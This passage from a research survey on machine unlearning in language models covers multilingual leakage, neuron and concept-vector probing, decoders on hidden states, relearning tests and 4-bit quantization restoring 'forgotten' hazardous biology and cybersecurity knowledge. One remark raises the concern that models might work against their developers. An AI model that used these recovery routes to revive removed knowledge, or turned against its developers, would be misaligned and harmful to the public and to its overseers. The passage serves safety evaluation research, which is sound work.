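Translating the questions without adversarial prompts recovered much less. Gupta and colleagues asked the same four models the 40 questions about the two TOFU authors in seven languages, and 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, 2.5% to 5% in French, 2.5% in Chinese, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

These results are not enough to conclude that unlearning carries over well to other languages. An answer counted as a leak only if its wording overlapped enough with the correct answer, and a correct answer in Arabic would share hardly any words with one in English. This may partly explain the higher rates in German, Spanish and French. There is also no corresponding figure for the model before unlearning. It had learned about these authors only from English text, so it may never have been able to answer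 in Hindi.

Lynch and colleagues and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* both tested the Harry Potter model in other languages, but their results differed on how well the unlearning carried over. Harry Potter is probably a harder case than TOFU, because a model can learn about the books from texts in many languages, and unlearning in English may not affect all of that knowledge. It is still unclear from the three studies how much translation matters for real subjects.

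### Facts that follow from the forgotten one

A question can also require the forgotten fact without asking for it directly. Yang and colleagues built the FaithUn benchmark to test this, using 664 basic questions about 200 famous people. If a model has to forget that Tom Cruise is a US citizen, it should also be unable to use that fact to say which continent his country is in. But it should still know that Andy Warhol was a US citizen, which is a separate fact with the same answer. The benchmark has 1,714 questions that depend on a forgotten fact and 4,671 that only share its answer.

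In one example, gradient ascent with a retain term made Gemma-2 2B forget Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship, but the model's probability of naming the right currency for her country stayed at 0.58. The same method, applied to Khloé Kardashian's birthplace, also lowered the model's probability of naming Los Angeles as the singer Jamie Grace's birthplace, which is correct, from 0.56 to 0.26. It had weakened the answer "Los Angeles" more generally, which again suggests that training had acted on the words of the answer.

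Yang and colleagues summarise the linked questions in one score,

M = ½ [(100 − A_f) + A_t],

where A_f is accuracy on questions linked to forgotten facts and A_t is accuracy on questions linked to facts the model should keep. A model that answers both equally well scores 50, whether it knows everything or nothing. If it guessed at the forgotten links (33%) and answered 80% of the others correctly, it would score 73.5. These are the results for Gemma-2 2B after it unlearned 5% of the basic questions:

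| Method | Other facts | Facts with the same answer | Linked-fact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0% | 79.6% | 48.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 48.9% | 37.2% | 48.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 77.6% | 66.5% | 53.2 |
| NPO | 60.8% | 52.8% | 49.5 |
| RMU | 79.0% | 67.7% | 53.1 |
| KLUE | 83.0% | 74.7% | 58.2 |

None of the older methods did much better than 50. The score doesn't show whether the forgotten links survived or the model lost the others along with them. Gradient ascent damaged everything else, so it seems likely that it removed the other links too. *UIPE* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on a fact weakens related facts at first, but the effect stops before training ends.

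Some of the linked questions are also poor tests. In one, the model must choose the citizenship of Hillary Clinton's father from the United States, Spain and Vatican City. A model that had forgotten who her father was could still get this right.

Yang and colleagues designed KLUE to separate a fact from the words of its answer. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer, subtracts what the neuron contributes to the same answer after unrelated questions, and trains only the 5% of neurons that then score highest. This protected knowledge of Jamie Grace's birthplace and reduced the probability of the right currency for DeGeneres from 0.58 to 0.22. But the average improvement was modest, and it disappeared on questions with another step in the chain. On questions such as what the highest point is on the continent of someone's home country, KLUE scored 49.7, the same as the original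 model.

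## Looking inside unlearned models for what remains

Some researchers examine a model's weights and activations because its answers alone can't show whether unlearning has removed a fact, such as the year of Stephen King's birth, or only suppressed it.

### What a single neuron adds

For every token it reads, a model keeps a running state, which is a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from this state and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model takes the inner product of the state with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. These products are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities.

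In a feed-forward layer, each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. The layer's whole contribution is

o = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

where mⱼ is the activation of neuron j, which depends on the text, and vⱼ is its vector, which is part of the weights and stays the same for every text.

Since vⱼ goes into the same state that the model later compares with its vocabulary, researchers can compare vⱼ with the vocabulary directly. They take the inner product of vⱼ with every token's vector and list the highest-scoring tokens. For example, suppose a model uses two numbers per vector, with v = (2, −1), "wand" = (3, 1) and "tax" = (−1, 2). The inner products are 5 and −4, so a positive activation makes "wand" more probable and "tax" less probable. This reading is only approximate because later layers also process what the neuron added.

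Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add as well as what activates them. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, likewise concludes that neurons can be described concisely and behave predictably.

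Being able to read neurons doesn't make facts easy to delete. The John neuron contributes to a fact about hacking and a fact about the Bible, so destroying it could affect both. Facts are also spread across many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, deletion required changing between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the research. When the researchers interfered with the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead.

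### Concept vectors before and after unlearning

If a neuron's vector represents a concept, researchers can check whether unlearning has changed that vector. Hong, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark for this, called ConceptVectors, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025). A concept vector is a feed-forward vector whose highest-scoring tokens clearly belong to one concept. For Harry Potter, these tokens include "Harry", "wand", "Hog" and "Herm", where the last two are the beginnings of "Hogwarts" and "Hermione".

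The researchers searched the chat version of Llama 2 7B and another open-weight model, OLMo 7B, which each have 352,256 such vectors. They discarded 30% of the vectors in every layer with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of each remaining vector expressed a concept, and checked the best ones by hand. Vectors in early layers mostly stood for general themes or grammar, such as plural verbs, so the researchers kept only those from the middle and upper layers.

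Because a suggestive list of words doesn't prove that the model uses the vector, Hong and colleagues added random noise to one vector at a time, left all other weights unchanged, and asked the model questions about that vector's concept and five others. They kept a vector only if the answers about its concept changed substantially and the other answers stayed similar. This test eliminated 19.2% of the 130 candidates in Llama and 26.5% of the 245 in OLMo, leaving 285 in total.

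They then applied existing unlearning methods to these concepts. The table shows some of the results for Llama. The word-list column compares a vector's top tokens before and after unlearning, dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. The other columns measure how closely the wording of the model's answers matches its earlier answers, with 1 meaning identical.

| Method | Overlap of word lists | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
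|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, trained towards an empty reply | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Noise added to the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

An overlap of 0.988 between lists of 200 tokens means that about 199 tokens stayed on the list. Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO greatly changed what the model said about a concept but left its concept vector almost untouched. MEMIT, a method for editing facts directly in feed-forward layers, changed the vectors more and did less damage to other answers.

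Damaging the concept vector itself removed most of the word list, leaving about 22 of the 200 tokens, and hardly affected other concepts. Hong and colleagues regard this as the best trade-off. But answers about the concept stayed much closer to the originals than with any other method, presumably because other weights held part of the knowledge. The side effects were small partly because the researchers had excluded from the benchmark every vector whose damage disturbed other answers.

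RMU's overlap of 0.999 is also less informative than it looks, because RMU in its original form changes weights in only three layers, so most concept vectors elsewhere in the model could not have changed. RMU might still have prevented the model from using them.

Hong and colleagues looked for signs of such use in ten concepts whose vectors held an unusually large share of the knowledge. Before unlearning, the vectors' average activation on questions about their concepts was 2.50. It fell to 2.14 after gradient ascent with a retain term and to 1.42 after DPO. The most effective adversarial prompts raised it to 3.51 and 2.92 respectively, so the unlearned models could still activate the vectors strongly. The same prompts also raised activation in the original model, to 4.02, which suggests that they amplify the concept in any model rather than specifically undoing the unlearning.

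On these ten concepts, damaging the vectors also protected well against adversarial prompts. In Llama, answers about the damaged concept had an overlap of at most 0.05 with the original answers, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for other concepts. Most other methods could match this protection only by doing more harm to other concepts. This is good evidence that the vectors matter for concepts stored so compactly, but we can infer little from it about a field like virology, for which no single vector is likely to be enough.

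### The letter and the text of an answer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had already put through unlearning and released. The unlearning was meant to remove the knowledge covered by the cybersecurity part of WMDP, Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

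The usual WMDP score depends on which of the letters A to D a model gives the highest probability. An alternative is to remove the letters and compare the probabilities the model gives to the texts of the four answers. Suppose the question is where Maren Ostrow grew up, and the right answer, Port Ellery, is option A. After unlearning, the model might give the letters probabilities of 0.24, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.24, so its answer, C, is marked wrong and it seems to be guessing. Yet it might give "Port Ellery" a probability of 0.002 and each of the other three towns 0.0004 or less, in which case scoring by text would mark it right.

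The difference was large in the released models. 新智元 reports that some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when answering by letter, but that 14 of the 23 still ranked the right text first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

That result needs careful interpretation. "Most" means only more than half, so a model could have lost nearly half of those answers and still be among the 14. Even a model with no knowledge of the subject would rank some right answers first, because the right answer is sometimes the most natural-sounding one. Longer texts also tend to be less probable, as in the tests of stereotypes, so the ranking depends on how one corrects for length. A ranking also doesn't show how far all the probabilities have fallen. In the example, "Port Ellery" ranks first with a probability of only 0.002, and the model would hardly ever say it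 unprompted.

Still, guessing is unlikely to explain right answers on most questions in 14 models. In the tests on Stephen King, refusal training lowered the probability of written answers but barely affected the choice of letter. Many of the cybersecurity models showed the reverse, with the knowledge still present in their text even though they chose the wrong letter. A developer who tests only written answers or only letter choices could therefore miss knowledge that remains.

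A model can choose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions without having unlearned anything. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported preliminary experiments in *Circuits Updates* in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions. When the researchers added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Signals associated with harm and refusal were drawing the model's attention away from the correct option. Weakening a single internal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, so the model evidently still contained the knowledge it needed.

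### Disrupting the computation or blocking its result

Shone and Dunlap traced the low letter scores to two mechanisms. One works somewhat like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a system behaves. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which activates certain neurons that disrupt later computations. The score can fall even if the stored facts are unchanged, because the model can't process the question properly. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful by letter score worked this way.

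This agrees with what the RMU paper reported about CUT, RMU's predecessor. It may also explain why such methods work on questions that training never covered, since the model only has to recognise the subject, which is much easier than finding and deleting every fact in it. It would also explain why these methods damage answers to harmless questions about the same subject.

In the other mechanism, the right answer seems to form about halfway through the layers, and the last layers then lower its probability. 新智元 attributes this pattern to gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to make unlearning withstand further training. These methods strengthened neurons that were already active on every kind of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50, but by a factor of several hundred for TAR. This supports the idea that the Stephen King results arose because training changes only the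 last step before an answer.

In both cases, small internal changes could bring answers back. In several models, returning a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. In models unlearned with CUT and K-FADE, hazardous questions shifted the activations in a common direction. Cancelling that shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. If these percentages refer to questions the models had known, these models were not among the 14, since they started below half, and the count of 14 would leave out models that also kept much of the knowledge.

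*Erase or Hide?* had proposed a related explanation a year earlier. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, distinguish between weakening the neurons that support an answer and recruiting others that work against it. They call the second group spurious unlearning neurons. To measure a neuron's influence on the probability P of an answer, they multiply its activation h by the slope of P with respect to h:

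A = h × ∂P/∂h

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the slope roughly estimates how much the neuron contributes to the answer's probability. With an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.1, the influence is 0.2, so the neuron supports the answer. With an activation of 3 and a slope of −0.1, the influence is −0.3, so the neuron masks it. The positive influences should shrink if unlearning removed the knowledge, while the negative ones should grow if it only hid the knowledge.

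The researchers used five common methods to make small Llama and Qwen models unlearn celebrity facts from their FaithUn benchmark. In most of the unlearned models, the negative influences grew considerably more than the positive ones shrank. With gradient ascent and a retain term, the supporting neurons lost influence only in the last layers. The masking appeared mainly in the parts of the model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, so the model may have had trouble connecting a name in the question with the facts about that person.

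This measure probably exaggerates the masking. The slope of a probability with respect to its token's raw score is p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 0.21 when p is 0.3. So if a model merely becomes less certain of an answer, influences in both directions can grow even when no neuron has changed its role. This might partly explain why Yang and colleagues found that positive influences had sometimes grown too, which they describe as surprising.

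In another test, which avoids this problem, they converted the model's activations at each layer into token probabilities and checked whether the right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In a model without the fact, it should score higher about half the time. After gradient ascent with a retain term, it scored higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. A model has to contain some information about which answer is right to rank it lower so consistently.

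Yang and colleagues' method, SSIUU, adds a penalty on the growth of negative influence. It brought the comparison back to about 50%, and Llama's accuracy on other facts was 84.7%, compared with 81.0% without the penalty and 89.2% before unlearning. The unlearned facts were also harder to restore with further training. Penalizing the suppression of a fact seems to make training remove more of it.

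### Training a decoder on the hidden states

A model's running state at a given layer, or hidden state, can contain information that never affects the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues give a mathematical reason in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. Suppose that moving the final state in some direction raises the score of every token by 2. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. A fact could therefore alter the state along this direction and be undetectable from the model's answers.

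Few directions will be perfectly invisible, so the paper proves a bound for the others. Let S be the sensitive content, C the text so far and Z the next token. Let ε be the most by which any token's score departs from a shift common to all tokens when the state moves one unit in the direction. Under some assumptions about random variation in the state,

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ),

where I is mutual information and μ is the average position along the direction for a given content. As ε approaches zero, the output reveals nothing along this route. The paper's lower bound on the information in the state itself doesn't depend on ε at all, so it can stay large. The theorem establishes that a model can hide information completely without losing it. Whether actual methods do this is a question for experiments.

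Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer, or decoder, for each layer of an unlearned model. They trained each decoder on 80% of the forget set to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states, then tested it on the remaining 20%. One question, based on a news article, was when Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer was 2005. The model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO and 2000 after SimNPO, but decoders attached three layers before the end gave 2005 in both cases.

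The gap also appeared in long passages. Before unlearning, a model's continuations of news articles scored 56.3 for similarity to the real text. NPO reduced the score to 0.3 and two other methods reduced it to 0.0, but decoders could still recover a significant amount of the text from several of the model's layers.

On WMDP's biology questions, the comparison between methods changed almost completely. RMU had the best (lowest) multiple-choice score, 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But when decoders wrote out the answers, they recovered substantially more from the RMU model. Choosing among options is a different task from generating an answer. The linear probes that Li and colleagues had used on RMU models had also evidently missed a lot.

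However, a decoder this powerful could learn some of the answers from its own training questions. For a 7-billion-weight model, it has more than 100 million weights, and the researchers trained it for up to 50 passes over the data. The risk is especially high on TOFU, where 20 questions concern the same author and often overlap. Testing on separate questions reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Measuring how much the decoder itself contributes requires training one in the same way on a model that never saw the material.

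Reisizadeh and colleagues also used the decoders in a training method, PARS, which changes the model so that even a well-trained decoder has difficulty recovering the answers. On TOFU, the share of answers that implied the correct one fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, compared with 18.6% for NPO. The difference was much smaller with 64 attempts per question, when PARS leaked 73.7% and NPO 75.9%. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that PARS achieves perfect forgetting on TOFU, although some of the 73.7% would be lucky guesses, as in the earlier tests with repeated questions.

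### From a readable trace to usable knowledge

These measurements could all be correct without showing that an unlearned model can still use the knowledge. A concept vector for Harry Potter contains "wand" and "Herm", but it doesn't specify that Hermione is his friend. An unlearned model might also keep the vector but lose whatever activated it at the right moment. A decoder may even read information that the model doesn't use in its own answers, as with the gender of names in Llama-3.2-3B.

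Experiments that change the model answer this objection better than those that only read its internal state. Adding noise to a concept vector altered the answers about that concept, so those answers depended on the vector. Returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some right answers rank first, so much of what the model needed for those answers must still have been in place. However, the restored neurons came from the original model and could have brought some knowledge back. If deleting a single fact usually takes 44 neurons or more, a few dozen could perhaps restore one or two facts, but they are unlikely to contain a large part of what WMDP tests. Reintroduced knowledge is less likely to explain the effect of cancelling a common shift in the activations, because one direction cannot hold the answers to hundreds of questions.

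Even so, ranking the right answer above three wrong ones requires much less than helping someone carry out an attack, because the test supplies the right answer. Such a model may give some help to a person who already has four candidate answers, but very little to someone who has none. The cybersecurity results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that these methods remove knowledge, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the remaining danger.

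Hidden traces matter most in open-weight models, because customers who can only send questions to a company's server cannot alter neurons or attach decoders.

A missing trace is even weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Hong and colleagues examined only feed-forward layers, but models may also store facts in attention layers. They also deliberately chose concepts that were easy to locate, and rarer knowledge may leave no vector with a recognisable word list.

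## Further training as a test of whether knowledge was removed

Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge by training an unlearned model further and checking whether the removed knowledge returns. But this training can itself teach the model the removed material. If someone trains an unlearned model on the fact that Maren Ostrow grew up in Port Ellery, and it then answers correctly when asked where Ostrow grew up, it may have recovered the fact or learned it again. The relearning test on the Harry Potter model had this weakness. Measuring how quickly the answers return can resolve the ambiguity only if the speed is compared with that of a model that never saw the material.

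### Training on some facts and testing others

When further training brings back unlearned facts, the model may have kept them in its weights or learned them again from the training data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish these explanations by using facts that can't be guessed from one another. They make a model unlearn all of the facts and divide them at random into two groups, T and V. They then train the model on T and test it on V. Since T doesn't reveal the answers in V, a model that answers V correctly must still have had those answers in its weights.

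Training a model on some of the facts it was meant to unlearn can bring back the others, because unlearning often teaches a general behavior, such as answering badly whenever the subject is biology. Training on some biology facts undoes that behavior for the rest as well.

The test approximates the strictest standard of removal, zero mutual information (I) between the unlearned weights and what the model should have lost. For the answer Y to a single question, original weights θ and unlearned weights U(θ), this means

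I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model's original weights would have been slightly different, but the weights after unlearning should show no predictable difference.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- questions from MMLU, grouped into subject areas that have little in common
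- questions from WMDP, without those that overlapped or tested skills
- invented people with random years of birth

Llama 3 8B had learned the first three kinds in its original training, but the researchers had to fine-tune it on the birthdays. For unlearning, they tried gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on sentences that state wrong answers. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the later training and testing, so a method could not succeed just by disrupting one format. They mainly considered settings in which the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep.

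Their main measure is

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after training on T) / (accuracy of the original model on V after training on T).

For the three sets of facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would still have regained about 83% of the original's lead over guessing among four options. Even when the researchers applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, training on T brought back most of the answers in V.

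A more serious objection is that training on T could teach a model how to take the test. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports a similar test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. On the questions where further training improved the model's accuracy, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions. Some of the recovery on WMDP may therefore come from learning to pick the longest option, which requires no knowledge of cybersecurity. This can't explain the results on historical dates, where every option is a year.

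The results for the invented birthdays were different. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. The lower rates are close to the result for a model that had never seen the birthdays, which reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on T. These two methods therefore seem to have removed most of the birthdays.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. The birthdays were also random and unconnected to anything else the model knew, and a single dataset can't show which of these differences matters. In either case, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first insert invented facts by fine-tuning, may make unlearning methods look more thorough than they are.

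To check that the test could detect well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy was then 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the others. Training on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

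The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on T might not improve performance on V. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it is hard to apply to a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest.

### Who can change the weights

Roger argues for judging unlearning by what is left in the weights because this protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Even if many adversarial prompts fail to extract information, another might succeed unless the information is gone from the weights. Roger is also concerned about models that try to work against their developers, which could not use information they lacked.

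Deeb and Roger themselves raise the opposing view that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. Suppression would be as good as removal against people who can only send prompts to a company's server, if it withstood every prompt they were likely to try. Deeb and Roger answer that this is difficult to establish, and that researchers have overestimated how well models resist such prompts.

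The opposing view seems right for a model that stays on its developer's servers, provided that the developer keeps testing it. It doesn't hold for open-weight models, or for services that let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training on a small amount of loosely related text can reverse unlearning. Public medical articles were enough to make one unlearned model produce harmful knowledge again. A hospital that adapted an open-weight model to its own work might restore such knowledge by accident.

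### Knowledge that returns when a model is compressed

Forgotten knowledge can return even without further training, through quantization. Developers often quantize a finished model so that it needs less memory. They store each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few permitted values (four bits allow 16).

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the inventors of NPO, tested what rounding does to unlearned models. The models had trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The table shows the results for the novels, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely a model's continuation of a passage matched the real text.

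| Version | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with a KL penalty on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
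| NPO, with a KL penalty on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding the weights to 8 bits made little difference, but rounding them to 4 bits brought back much of the text in three of the four methods with a retain term. The text did not return after gradient ascent alone, but only because that method had destroyed the model. Across both collections, Zhang and colleagues calculate that methods with a retain term left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding.

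In the most striking case, the fifth row of the table, the share rose from 13% to 89%. The 89% is the unlearned model's 75.6 divided by the original model's 85.3, both measured after the same rounding. The 13% does not indicate poor unlearning, because a model that had never trained on the novels scored about the same.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect with the formula for rounding. A weight w becomes

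Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 200, the permitted values are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.56 apart with 8. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 30.5. With 4 bits, both numbers round to 25, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to 29.69 and 31.25, so it survives. Unlearning methods make small changes on purpose, to protect the model's other abilities. After 4-bit rounding, the unlearned model can therefore end up almost identical to the rounded original.

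Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measured the changes directly and found them 47 to 828 times smaller than the gaps between permitted values in a common 4-bit format. Recovery on hazardous biology questions was at most about 7 percentage points, much less than in the Harry Potter test. The methods that lost nothing under compression had mostly removed little to begin with, lowering accuracy on the forget set by an average of 1.6 points over 94 experiments.

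Small changes can survive rounding, though. If unlearning adds 0.5 to each of many weights and the permitted values are 25 apart, about one weight in fifty crosses a rounding boundary. Each of those moves by 25, so the average change is still 0.5. Yuan and Yuan (2026) argue in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* that many small changes should normally survive this way, and trace much of the problem to rounding during the unlearning itself.

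Common unlearning software stores weights in a 16-bit format whose permitted values are closer together near zero. Near 0.02 they are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight there rounds back to its old value every time a training step adds 0.00001. Near 0.001 the gaps are only about 0.000008, and the same step changes the weight. In the two most widely used sets of unlearning software, this rounding kept 83% to 95% of the weights from changing. The changes were concentrated in weights close to zero, where some 4-bit formats have a wide gap, so rounding the weights to those formats erases the changes.

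Yuan and Yuan then changed only the rounding during unlearning, switching to stochastic rounding. This method rounds up or down at random, favoring the nearer value, so that small steps add up over time. After compression to one 4-bit format, a Llama 2 model's score for reciting news articles it was meant to forget was 30.2 with ordinary rounding and 0.09 with stochastic rounding. The models in that comparison had taken unlearning too far. With less unlearning, compression raised the score by 24.9 points under ordinary rounding and by 2.1 under stochastic rounding.

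This is strong evidence that the software caused most of the effect in these models. The software isn't the whole cause, because stochastic rounding also allowed larger changes, which survive compression better. Some 4-bit formats hardly brought the text back even with ordinary rounding. Compression also barely changed the score for answering questions about the articles, which went from 49.4 to 48.4. Much of that knowledge had evidently survived the unlearning, since Zhang and colleagues report scores of 63.9 for the original model and 33.1 for one that never trained on the articles.

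The same software can freeze weights when it runs on one processor but not when it runs on several, so two laboratories could get different results from the same method. In some models, the freezing stopped unlearning from working at all. Yuan and Yuan recommend checking what share of the weights has changed before drawing conclusions about a method.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the changes large enough to survive 4-bit rounding by using bigger training steps only on the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. For NPO with training on the retain set, this lowered the score after rounding from 66.0 to 0.0. With gradient ascent, however, it also lowered a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2.

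Sadhu and colleagues restrict the changes to ten feed-forward layers and enlarge any change smaller than the smallest gap between permitted values. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 4 points lower after compression than before it, and the MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original model's. They say the changes are guaranteed to survive compression, which seems too strong because the gaps in this format are unequal, and a change the size of the smallest gap may not cross a larger one. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also concentrates its changes in a few layers. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning of hazardous knowledge held at 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of utility at 4.

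### Editing only what is specific to the forget set

Unlearning survives compression more easily than further training, which can repair the model. Sondej and Yang (2025) calculated the weight changes that would make a model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and found that the same changes would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely, and some damage the model's general knowledge of capitals. If unlearning a biology fact damages general biology knowledge in the same way, training on any biology text can repair that damage and restore the fact too.

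The CIR method sets these shared representations aside before changing any weights, and the researchers stopped it once the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. After further training on different facts, the drop in accuracy on hazardous biology was 80 times that of the best earlier method they tried, which they had allowed to do 30 times more damage. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier method produced almost no drop.

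Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) developed the idea further in *RepSelect*. In a feed-forward layer, each token's weight update depends on two lists of numbers, the incoming activations and the error signal passed back. They added up these updates over the forget set and found the directions in which the updates were strongest. On biology texts, the strongest directions in a model's activations represented broad ideas such as "virus" and "infection", or common English words. Weaker directions responded to details found only in specialised texts.

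RepSelect shrinks the strong directions before it changes any weights. If vᵢ is one of the directions and λᵢ its strength, an activation vector a becomes

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ) ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ vᵢ,

where ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ is an inner product and λ_min is the strength of the weakest direction in the sum. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest shrinks to a tenth, and the weakest stays as it is. The method treats the error signal in the same way.

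RepSelect keeps its edit away from the weights' most commonly used directions, where later training also makes much of its change. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 34% of the change that further training made within the analysed directions fell in the 50 strongest. The share was 33% to 41% for edits made by earlier unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect's.

Sondej and colleagues tested three models on five forget sets. Three of the sets contained knowledge (hazardous biology, cybersecurity and facts about real people) and two contained tendencies (encouraging cruelty to animals and flattering the user). The researchers allowed every method the same small loss of performance on ordinary text. They then trained the models on related material that left out the test questions, as Deeb and Roger had done, and measured the average probability the models gave to the tokens in the unwanted answers.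 In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five earlier methods. The table shows the results for hazardous biology on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after unlearning | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After training on related hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After training on ordinary biology texts | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
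| After rounding to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

After training on related facts, the RepSelect model scored 13 points below the original and the NPO model only 2 points below, so RepSelect's drop was 6.5 times as large. NPO had hardly changed the model within the damage limit, so this ratio reflects the weakness of the older methods as much as the strength of RepSelect. When the researchers allowed much more damage, the older methods still stayed above 11%. The RepSelect model scored 63.8% on MMLU, compared with 64.0% for the original.

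The 3.8% is good evidence that recovery has become much harder, but not that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger had warned that their test could fail if a method hid each fact separately. RepSelect works in the directions most specific to individual facts, where training on other facts has little effect, so it could pass the test by hiding facts this way. Sondej and colleagues partly address this with a version of the test that confines further training to the weaker directions. That version recovered only 2.7%. Another useful check would be to try decoders like those that read answers from inside other unlearned models.

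It's also unclear whether the model could still recognise the right answers, because the relearning results for RepSelect measure only the probability and wording of written answers. Sondej and Yang had found that one way of lowering an answer's probability stopped a model from recalling it but not from picking it out in a multiple-choice question. The relearning results also cover few facts, since the test has 95 biology questions and the forget set restates only about twice that number.

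Tendencies came back more easily than knowledge. On Llama, RepSelect lowered the probability of each token in responses encouraging animal cruelty to 12.8%, but further training raised it to 17.8%, only 13% below the original model after the same training. Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions compound over many tokens. A 50-token answer would be about a thousand times less likely, because 0.87 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.001. But that applies to one exact wording, and a model can encourage cruelty in many other ways, so the tendency itself may have weakened much less.

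### Predicting which unlearning will last

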